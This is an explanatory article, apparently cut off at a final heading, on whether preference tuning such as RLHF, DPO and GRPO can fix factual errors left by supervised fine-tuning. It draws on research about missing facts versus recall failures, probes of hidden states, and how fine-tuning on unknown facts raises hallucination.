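# Can Preference Tuning Correct Factual Gaps Left by Supervised Fine-Tuning?

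## What do supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning each change?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It writes an answer by drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers train the model in stages. Pretraining produces a base model: an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters, billions of numbers written together as θ, to give more probability to the tokens that actually come next in an enormous collection of documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model to reproduce example answers word by word. After that, preference tuning raises the probability of answers that ranked or scored higher and lowers the probability of the others.

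After SFT, a model still answers some factual questions wrongly. Whether preference tuning can correct these answers depends on why they are wrong and what information each kind of training gives the model.

For well-known facts, the later training stages change little except the form of the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts two models with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B is a base model from Meta, and Tülu 3 405B is the Allen Institute for AI's further-trained version of it. Both correctly name George W. Bush, but Llama continues with text about state governors, an executive order and calendar trivia, while Tülu adds only the dates of his two terms. Facts that appear on only a handful of web pages are a harder case.

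### One bridge, three kinds of error

Suppose someone asks a model when a little-known road bridge opened, and the model answers 1913 instead of 1931. That error could have arisen in at least three different ways.

- The model never stored the year. Perhaps no training document mentioned it, or one did and left no usable trace. No prompt brings out 1931 more often than guessing would. This is a missing fact.
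- The model stored the year but does not produce it when asked. Given the first half of a sentence from a local history page, it fills in 1931; given the plain question, it says 1913. This is a recall failure, a kind of error that recent tests suggest is common in large models.
- The model answered 1931 until a round of tuning, and has answered 1913 ever since. Here the training itself caused the error.

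The user sees the same wrong year in all three cases, but the repairs have little in common because of how the training objectives work.

### Supervised fine-tuning: copy this answer

SFT needs a dataset of N prompts, each with an example answer. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises, the loss, in its standard form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

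Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is its example answer, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives that answer after the prompt. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The negative logarithm turns it into a penalty, which is 0 if the probability is 1, about 0.7 if it is one half, and about 9.2 if it is one in ten thousand. Training lowers the sum of these penalties.

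SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, as Lambert points out, but the data and settings differ. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers and not questions. They also use a lower learning rate. OLMo 2, an open model, had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

The formula has no term for what the model has already stored. Training on the bridge question with the answer 1931 raises the probability of 1931, whether or not the model had already stored that year. It would raise the probability of 1913 in the same way if the person who wrote the example had put that year by mistake.

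### Preference tuning with a reward model

The classic form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard method in 2022. According to Lambert, its training began with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples. The second step used 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a network that scores the quality of an answer to a prompt with a single number. The last step used another 31,000 prompts to train the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

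The reward model learns from comparisons. People see two answers to one prompt and pick the better, and training adjusts the reward model until the picked answers tend to get the higher scores. The language model then trains towards this objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

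The first term is the expected reward. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts x from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers y that the model itself samples, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score from a reward model with parameters φ. The second term penalizes drift from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the SFT model at the start of this stage. The KL divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, measures this drift by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probabilities and the reference model's over the new model's answers. It is zero when the models agree exactly. β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could start producing kinds of answer for which the reward model's scores are meaningless, or collapse onto a few high-scoring replies.

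In theory, this objective has an exact solution. The best model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In the bridge example, suppose the reward is 1 for the answer 1931 and 0 for anything else, and β is 0.5. The right answer's multiplier is then e², or about 7.4. If 1931 had a probability of 20% under the reference model, tuning raises it to 65%, but if it started at one in ten thousand, it remains below one in a thousand.

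A smaller β makes the multiplier enormous (tens of billions at β = 0.04), so the penalty does little to keep the model from learning rare answers. The practical obstacle is sampling, because the model has to write 1931 at least once before training can reward that answer.

### DPO: learning from fixed pairs

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is expensive and can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution can be turned around to express the reward through the model's own probabilities, which makes a separate reward model unnecessary. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the gain of an answer y, which is the change in the logarithm of its probability since tuning began:

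$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Training then minimises a loss that compares two gains:

$$\text{DPO loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The average runs over a fixed dataset, in which each item is a prompt x with a chosen answer $y_w$ (w for "winning") and a rejected answer $y_l$ (l for "losing"). A gain is positive if the answer is more probable now than under the reference model, and negative if it is less probable. As before, β sets how strongly moving away from the reference model is penalized. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. At the start, the model is identical to the reference model, so both gains are zero, σ returns one half and the loss is about 0.69. Each update pushes the chosen answer's gain up and the rejected answer's gain down, which lowers the loss. The loss depends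 only on the difference between the two gains, so it can fall even while both answers become less probable, provided the rejected answer's gain falls more.

The "chosen" answer is the better of the two in its pair, but it isn't necessarily true. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a long chosen answer often mixes correct and incorrect sentences, and that ordinary DPO raises the probability of all of them. If the chosen paragraph about the bridge gets the architect right and the year wrong, ordinary DPO makes both the correct name and the wrong year more likely.

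### GRPO: scoring a group of samples

The third objective goes back to sampling. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer i gets a reward $r_i$. The method then grades every answer against its own group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

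The result, $\hat{A}_i$, is the answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage, and training makes those tokens more probable if it is positive and less probable if it is negative. The full objective also caps the size of each update and adds a KL penalty like the one in RLHF. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for the second large network that earlier methods used to estimate the expected reward.

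*DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a trained reward model. When answers can be checked, developers can instead give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is called reinforcement learning with correctness rewards. If the model answers the bridge question eight times and gives the correct answer, 1931, twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight answers are wrong, the question contributes nothing, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is therefore zero.

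It therefore matters whether a model can produce the right answer at all in several tries. This is usually measured by pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *DeepSeekMath* compared pass@k with majority voting, which takes the most frequent of the k answers as the model's reply. On two sets of maths problems, reinforcement learning raised the majority-vote score but not pass@k, so the model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The paper notes that one possible reason is its training set-up, which reused questions from the SFT stage and sampled answers with a basic method. Solving maths problems also differs from recalling a date, because a model can work out the answer step by step.

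### Where the answers come from

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts all these methods by who wrote the answers the model trains on. On-policy training uses answers written by the current model, while off-policy training uses answers from other sources, such as a person, another model or an earlier version of the same model.

| Method | Source of the answers | What the training signal contains |
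|---|---|---|
| SFT | People, documents or another model | The full text of an answer to copy |
| DPO | A fixed set of pairs, from the SFT model or from elsewhere | Two full answers and which one won |
| RLHF with a reward model | The current model | A score that stands in for human preference |
| Reinforcement learning with correctness rewards | The current model | Right or wrong |

DPO only partly fits this scheme. In the original recipe, the SFT model writes both answers in each pair, so at the start of training they are the model's own. The pairs then stay fixed while the model changes, and many developers instead use public datasets that other models produced. *DeepSeekMath* tested the effect of using old samples, though with a simpler method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. Samples from the starting model worked about as well as samples from the current model early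 in training, but the current model's samples were clearly better later on.

The last column of the table matters most for factual errors. An SFT example can state the year 1931, and so can a chosen answer written by somebody who knew it, so either can supply the fact whether or not the model already had it. A correctness reward only marks an answer the model has already written as right or wrong. If the model only ever writes 1913, 1924 and 1908, the reward rules out those three years but doesn't show which other year is correct. The model might eventually produce 1931 by chance, but it would have to start guessing again for the next bridge.

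Zhao and colleagues make a similar but more general distinction between support expansion, where training lets the model give answers it would practically never have given before, and policy reshaping, where training shifts probability among answers it already gives. They say that SFT can do either, that DPO on fixed pairs usually reshapes, and that reinforcement learning also mostly reshapes unless strong exploration or outside guidance helps it expand support. They present these as tendencies and expect mixed cases.

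### Knowledge from fine-tuning, behaviour from alignment?

A popular summary is that fine-tuning teaches a model knowledge, while preference tuning, or "alignment", teaches it behaviour. On this view, a factual gap left by SFT is a gap in the data, and preference tuning cannot close it.

In academic research, the idea goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference tuning. Crowd workers who compared answers to 300 prompts rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of an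 OpenAI model trained with RLHF in 65% of cases.

Zhou and colleagues count SFT as part of alignment and hypothesize that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. Their hypothesis therefore contradicts the popular claim that SFT teaches knowledge, and supports only the accompanying claim that preference tuning changes how the model answers. Their experiment is also weak evidence about obscure facts, since crowd workers choosing the better of two answers will rarely notice a wrong year for a bridge.

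Later researchers disagree about whether SFT adds knowledge. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the dominant view as being that SFT draws out abilities from pretraining and adds no new knowledge. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Factuality of Large Language Models*, agree that general-purpose models get most of their facts in pretraining, but report that SFT on a specialised field can supply facts that pretraining lacked, without removing all the errors. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that suitable later training makes a model much better at taking in new knowledge and using it to answer multi-step questions. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Lambert calls it wrong, mainly because reinforcement learning now produces large gains in reasoning that changes in style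 can't explain.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, note that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", and they propose measuring the length of the shortest program that gets a given model to a given score on a task. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough to adapt a base model to strong performance. Such a small change may be superficial for mathematics, translation and following instructions, the tasks they tested, but a change of that size could still add many new facts. Eight bits can pick out one year from 256, so 151 kilobytes could hold about 150,000 opening years, not counting the code to look them up.

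The second half of the slogan, that preference tuning changes only behaviour, is also doubtful. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) stresses that SFT and RLHF both change the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge. Preference tuning can also change how much of a model's output is true. Gu and colleagues applied ordinary DPO to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using pairs that an automatic checker had ranked by accuracy, and the share of correct sentences on unseen topics rose from 49% to 68%. The same checker graded the output, which makes the gain look larger; a different checker, FactScore, showed a rise from 19% to 23%. By the first checker's count, incorrect sentences fell from 476 to 206, while correct ones went from 461 to 447. This is what one would expect if DPO had taught the model what to leave out.

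If the slogan holds for the bridge example, fine-tuning on the right year should fix the answer when the year is missing and do no harm elsewhere. Preference tuning should change how the model phrases its answer but not the year it gives, whether the model never stored 1931, stored it but fails to recall it, or already had it right.

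## Is the fact missing, or does the model fail to recall it?

A test that only marks answers right or wrong can't distinguish a missing fact from a recall failure, because both score zero. The two need different fixes. If the fact is missing, someone has to train the model on text that states it or add a document containing it to the prompt. If the model has stored the fact but fails to recall it, training or prompting that makes it easier to retrieve may be enough.

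Tests sometimes mark correct answers wrong. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on medical exam questions. Its score on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, then fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests barely moved. They examined 300 trivia questions that the model had got right before the fine-tuning and wrong after it. In 77% of them, the answer had the wrong length or format for the exact-match grader. With four worked examples added to the prompt, the model got 90% of the 300 right, so most of the apparent forgetting was a change in how it wrote its answers.

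### Testing storage and recall separately

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built WikiProfile, a benchmark that tests storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test storage, they gave the model the opening of the band's Wikipedia page, cut off just before Paterson's name, and let it continue the text. Models trained as assistants don't always continue a text in the expected way, so in a second version they followed the passage with a question asking for the bassist's name.

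To test recall, they took the passage away and asked four plain questions. Two direct questions asked who the bassist was, in different phrasings. Two reverse questions named Paterson and asked for the band. The model answered every question eight times, and each question q got a grade:

$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{correct answers} + \text{incorrect answers}}$$

The grade leaves out answers too vague to count either way. The definitions of storage ("encoding") and reliable recall ("knowing") for a fact f are then:

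$$\text{encodes } f:\;\; \exists\, q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad \text{knows } f:\;\; \forall\, q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

$E_f$ contains the two tests with the passage, and $Q_f$ contains the four plain questions. A model encodes a fact if it usually gets at least one of the passage tests right, and knows the fact if it usually gets all four plain questions right.

The study covered 13 models, each with and without thinking (writing out intermediate text before answering). The storage test used only answers without thinking, because a model that reasons at length might work out a fact it never stored. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and graded more than four million answers. A second grader, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, agreed with Gemini's grades on 98% of a sample.

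Together, the tests sort every fact into one of five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for two leading commercial models and for the largest and smallest models the study tested from Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google.

| Profile | Stored? | Recalled? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
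| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | Not even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the facts in WikiProfile, and GPT-5 encodes 95%. Without thinking, however, Gemini fails to recall 26% of the facts even though it has stored them, and GPT-5 fails to recall 34%. Most of these models' errors are therefore recall failures.

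In the smallest models, most of the unknown facts were never stored. This is true of 87% of the facts that Gemma 3 1B doesn't know even with thinking, compared with 42% for Gemma 3 27B and 13% for Gemini 3 Pro. As the Gemma models grow from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of all tested facts that they never stored falls from 85% to 23%, but the share that they stored and can't recall even with thinking rises from 13% to 32%. A developer who fine-tunes a small model should therefore expect many more missing facts than the results for the leading models suggest.

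### Rare facts and reverse questions

Recall fails more often for rare facts than for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Among the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones. In the leading models, at least for Wikipedia, errors on rare facts are mostly a problem of recall. Earlier researchers usually took such errors as a sign that models lack the capacity to store the facts.

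The direction of the question also matters. Among the facts that GPT-5 encodes, it can answer the direct question for 83% and the reverse question for 74%. This is a form of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. But when models could pick from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for 9 of the 13 models they were easier. This suggests that the models learned the link in both directions, not just one, but have trouble producing the name. The wrong options may explain part of this result, though. In the Love and Money example, one of the three wrong options for the reverse question is a band that the question mentions and so rules out.

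Rephrasing a question while keeping its direction made no measurable difference in any of 104 comparisons.

### How far does the result reach?

The two definitions account for part of the gap between storage and recall. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes just one of two tests, but it has to pass all four to count as knowing it. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, despite being equally good at both kinds of test. Real results aren't independent, since a model that handles one phrasing usually handles the other, but a fairer comparison would use the direct questions alone. GPT-5 fails those for 17% of the facts it encodes, or about 16% of all facts. That is half the headline figure, but more than three times the 5% of facts it doesn't encode.

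A model could also pass the test by guessing the answer from the passage. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that shouldn't be guessable this way, and Gemma 3 1B's poor scores on the same passages suggest that they mostly succeeded. A larger model is presumably better at guessing, though. Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it, because a model might have stored a fact in a form that neither passage test detects.

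A different test supports the same conclusion. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with answers longer than one token. A random first token made every model worse.

The cue itself carries information, since anyone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. To check for this, Sok and colleagues compared the correct first token with an incorrect one that began the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned about the same probability. In four models, confidence in the continuation was higher after the correct token in 60 to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. So the models hold some information about the right answer that they don't use, but the preference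 is modest, and the share of errors that the cue corrects probably overstates the share that are recall failures.

The study's biggest limit is its choice of Wikipedia, which developers are likely to prioritize in training data. The facts in WikiProfile come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, so even the rare facts are about subjects with their own page. A model can't have stored what its training text never contained or implied, so a wrong answer is much more likely to mean a missing fact when the question is about something private, such as a hospital's internal drug protocol, or an event that happened after the training data ended. Specialist facts probably fall in between, depending on how much has appeared in public.

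Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other collections of text. Later work doesn't always test this. For example, *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a study of how models find words, takes the recall bottleneck as its starting point. An organisation could run Calderon and colleagues' test on its own documents, because the questions are built automatically and profiling one leading model costs about $500.

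How a model stores a fact may also depend on the task. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that a model relies on different parameters for the same fact when the task changes. A model that correctly completes a sentence about the bridge may therefore store the year in a form that works for completing sentences, but lack an equally good version for answering questions. If so, training on questions would partly have to teach the model a second way to retrieve the fact.

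### Signals inside the model

All of these tests are based on what the model writes. Other researchers examine its hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether an answer is correct. If the probe picks out the right answer when the model doesn't give it, the model may contain knowledge that doesn't appear in its output.

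Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a measurement. For each question they collected correct and incorrect answers, mostly by sampling the model 1,000 times, and scored them all. They define the model's knowledge of the answer as

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}$$

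The result depends on the scoring method. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. The internal score comes from a probe. If K is higher with the probe than with every external score, the model is said to have hidden knowledge.

The paper's example is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same designation, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Ranking the answers by probability put 3 of the 8 pairs in the right order. The probe ordered all 8 correctly and ranked "Volvo Buses" highest, although the model hadn't written that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

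Over about 1,700 questions and three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions (7% by a stricter count), the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the true answer never appeared in the 1,000 samples. In such cases, reinforcement learning with correctness rewards would rarely sample a right answer to reward.

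Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of trivia error, and it helped most where the model's own answers showed no preference for the correct one. Similarly, in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes identified the correct option more often than the models chose it.

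These results have limitations. Orgad and colleagues found that when a probe trained on one kind of task was tested on another, it rarely did better than a simple measure based on output probabilities, so it isn't detecting a general signal for truth. A probe may also learn what correct answers tend to look like. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that in the usual set-up, where the model writes its own answers, a classifier using ten simple features of the visible answer text did as well as probes or better. Gekhman and colleagues didn't include such a classifier among their external scores, and they tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

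If the model writes the correct answer in another context, that is stronger evidence of a recall failure than a probe result, because the model alone produces the answer. The two methods may also detect the same knowledge. Calderon and colleagues suggest that, with the right context, a model would produce some of the knowledge that seems to be visible only in its internals.

### Why thinking helps

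For stored facts, one such context is text that the model itself generates. In the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5 to 20% of the facts that they neither encoded nor could recall directly. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it shrank the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

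Thinking might help by making the answers more varied, so that one happens to be right. Calderon and colleagues rule this out as the main cause in models trained to think, because thinking made those models more consistent. The Gemma models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, became less consistent. Thinking might also help the model work out the answer from other facts. It helps more with encoded facts than with others, which is evidence against this explanation. That evidence is not decisive, because a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

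*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated how thinking helps models answer factual questions. It used three models whose thinking can be turned on and off, and sampled 100 answers to each question. With thinking on, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k answers is correct) was higher at every k, and in one case nearly doubled. The gap often widened as k grew, so thinking brought out answers that the models would hardly ever have given otherwise. Questions that needed several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, which again suggests that the models were retrieving facts rather than reasoning their way to them.

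Part of the gain comes from extra computation alone, because the model performs more computation as it processes more tokens, even if they carry no information. The researchers replaced the thinking text of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 21% without thinking to 26% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 46% to 55% on EntityQuestions, which asks simple questions about people and things. Too much filler lowered accuracy, and filler never matched real thinking.

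The rest of the benefit of thinking seems to come from recalling related facts. With thinking turned off, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking turned on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. The researchers then took the facts from that list, removed the statement that gave the answer, and put the remaining facts into the prompt. The model now answered correctly with thinking turned off. When they used filler text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, short lists of related facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

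The model can also get these intermediate facts wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, 41% of the thinking texts with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71% and 32%. Hard questions produce more errors at every stage, which explains some of the difference, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared thinking texts for the same question.

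Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, show that reasoning models don't produce their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can also make direct recall more reliable, provided the model already produces the right answer occasionally.

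## What happens when supervised fine-tuning teaches facts the model does not know?

People who write example answers for SFT can't see which facts a model has stored. They write what is true, so their answers mix facts the model can recall with facts it lacks. When a model is trained on a fact it lacks, it may not store that fact in a usable form. The training can also make it worse at recalling facts it already held, or teach it to respond whether or not it knows the answer.

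Much of the work on this question builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They trained PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, on short factual questions from EntityQuestions and varied how many of the answers were new to the model.

### Four levels of knowledge

To do this, they first had to find out what the model knew. Their method, SLiCK, asks each question after ten different sets of four worked examples. After each set the model writes one greedy answer, taking the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, which include some randomness. That makes 170 answers per question. The measure is the share that match the true answer a, calculated separately for greedy answers (temperature T = 0) and sampled ones (T = 0.5):

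$$P_{\text{Correct}}(q, a; T) = \frac{\text{answers to } q \text{ at temperature } T \text{ that match } a}{\text{all answers to } q \text{ at temperature } T}$$

| Level | Rule | Example question and true answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | 23% |
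| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | 36% |

MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts roughly correspond to what earlier sections called recall failures, and Unknown facts to missing facts. The match isn't exact, because a model that names occupations 160 times will sometimes guess "journalist" by luck, and, as *Inside-Out* suggested, a model may hold an answer that it never writes. The Unknown label was still reliable in practice, since after fine-tuning on other questions, the model never got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

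### Slow to learn, and costly once learned

Every training set had 6,142 questions, but the share of Unknown ones ranged from none to all. The test questions covered the same 12 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and capitals, but shared no people or places with the training questions. A correct test answer therefore had to come from what the model had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the Known ones (the other three levels together). When its accuracy on a separate development set peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it could reproduce most of the Known training answers but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. At that point the Unknown examples had done almost no harm, since leaving them out of the training set gave nearly the same test score.

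The harm came with longer training. After 50 passes, the model could reproduce every training answer, but the accuracy of a model trained only on Unknown questions had dropped from 37.5% to 25.8% on the full test set. On HighlyKnown test questions, which the base model had answered correctly every time, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A model trained for just as long on HighlyKnown questions still got 98.4% of them right.

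Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple equation to the results after every pass:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{Kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{Unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{Kn}}$ and $N_{\text{Unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. Learning a number of Known examples equal to a tenth of the training set adds about 0.7 points to test accuracy, and learning the same number of Unknown examples subtracts about 0.8. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy.

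Training on MaybeKnown facts worked better than training only on HighlyKnown facts. It raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% for HighlyKnown training, and barely lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown questions. So SFT can itself repair some recall failures, including for facts that aren't in the training set, if its examples are facts the model already recalls some of the time.

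### Why a few examples rarely store a usable fact

When a model "learns" an Unknown example in this experiment, it reproduces the answer to that exact question. It may not be able to use the fact in any other way.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed how large this difference can be in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, the models could memorise it but still failed almost every question. Larger models, longer pretraining and different fine-tuning settings didn't help.

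Varying the wording raised accuracy in the next part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023). Average accuracy was 9.7% with one biography per person and 96.6% with five that differed in wording and sentence order.

Probes of the hidden states suggest why varied biographies help. After training on them, a probe could read a person's details from the hidden state at their name. After training on a single version, the details also depended on the other words of the biography, so a question containing only the name wasn't enough to retrieve them. Mixing the questions about half of the people into pretraining also helped, raising accuracy on the rest to 86.6%, even with one biography each. Giving some people many biographies also made it easier for the model to answer questions about the others.

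These models learned their facts in pretraining, so applying the result to SFT requires some inference. But SFT data usually vary even less, with one prompt and one answer for each fact, and further passes over the data repeat the same words. A model that has learned to answer "When did the bridge open?" with 1931 may not produce that year when someone asks how old the bridge is. This is one reason developers who want to teach a model new facts use synthetic documents, in which another model restates each fact in many ways.

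The reversal curse from the previous section is a second obstacle. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when the prompt gave the description first, the models assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Calderon and colleagues found a less complete failure for facts from Wikipedia, probably because pretraining texts state many real facts in both directions, while the invented facts appeared in only one.

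*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reversal curse remains even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare in any collection of text. In its experiments, models did much better on reverse questions when they were trained on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but the names left intact.

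### Forgetting without any new facts, and with them

The 2024 experiment showed that the new facts caused the damage, not long training alone. When Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown examples from a mixed training set, accuracy barely fell between its early peak and the end of training. But they tested only one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with three open models, using only facts from the highest and lowest levels of knowledge. They trained the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions, and tested it on held-out HighlyKnown questions.

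In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its held-out accuracy peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the Unknown answers, and held-out accuracy fell to 78%, levelling off once the model had learned them. When the researchers left the Unknown questions out, held-out accuracy stayed steady and ended at 96%. Both training sets used the same answer format, so the difference can't be explained by a change in format, which was the main cause of the apparent forgetting that Chen and colleagues studied.

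Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 11 to 12 points lower than when they were trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more on MaybeKnown questions, which test facts a model only half knew, with a drop of 18 to 19 points in the two larger models.

Training the small model on known facts alone also reduced its accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions, from about 16% to 4 or 5%. Training on the full mixture reduced it only to 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easy facts makes the model worse at retrieving hard ones. If so, an SFT set with no unfamiliar facts could still increase recall failures.

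### Two ways to limit the damage

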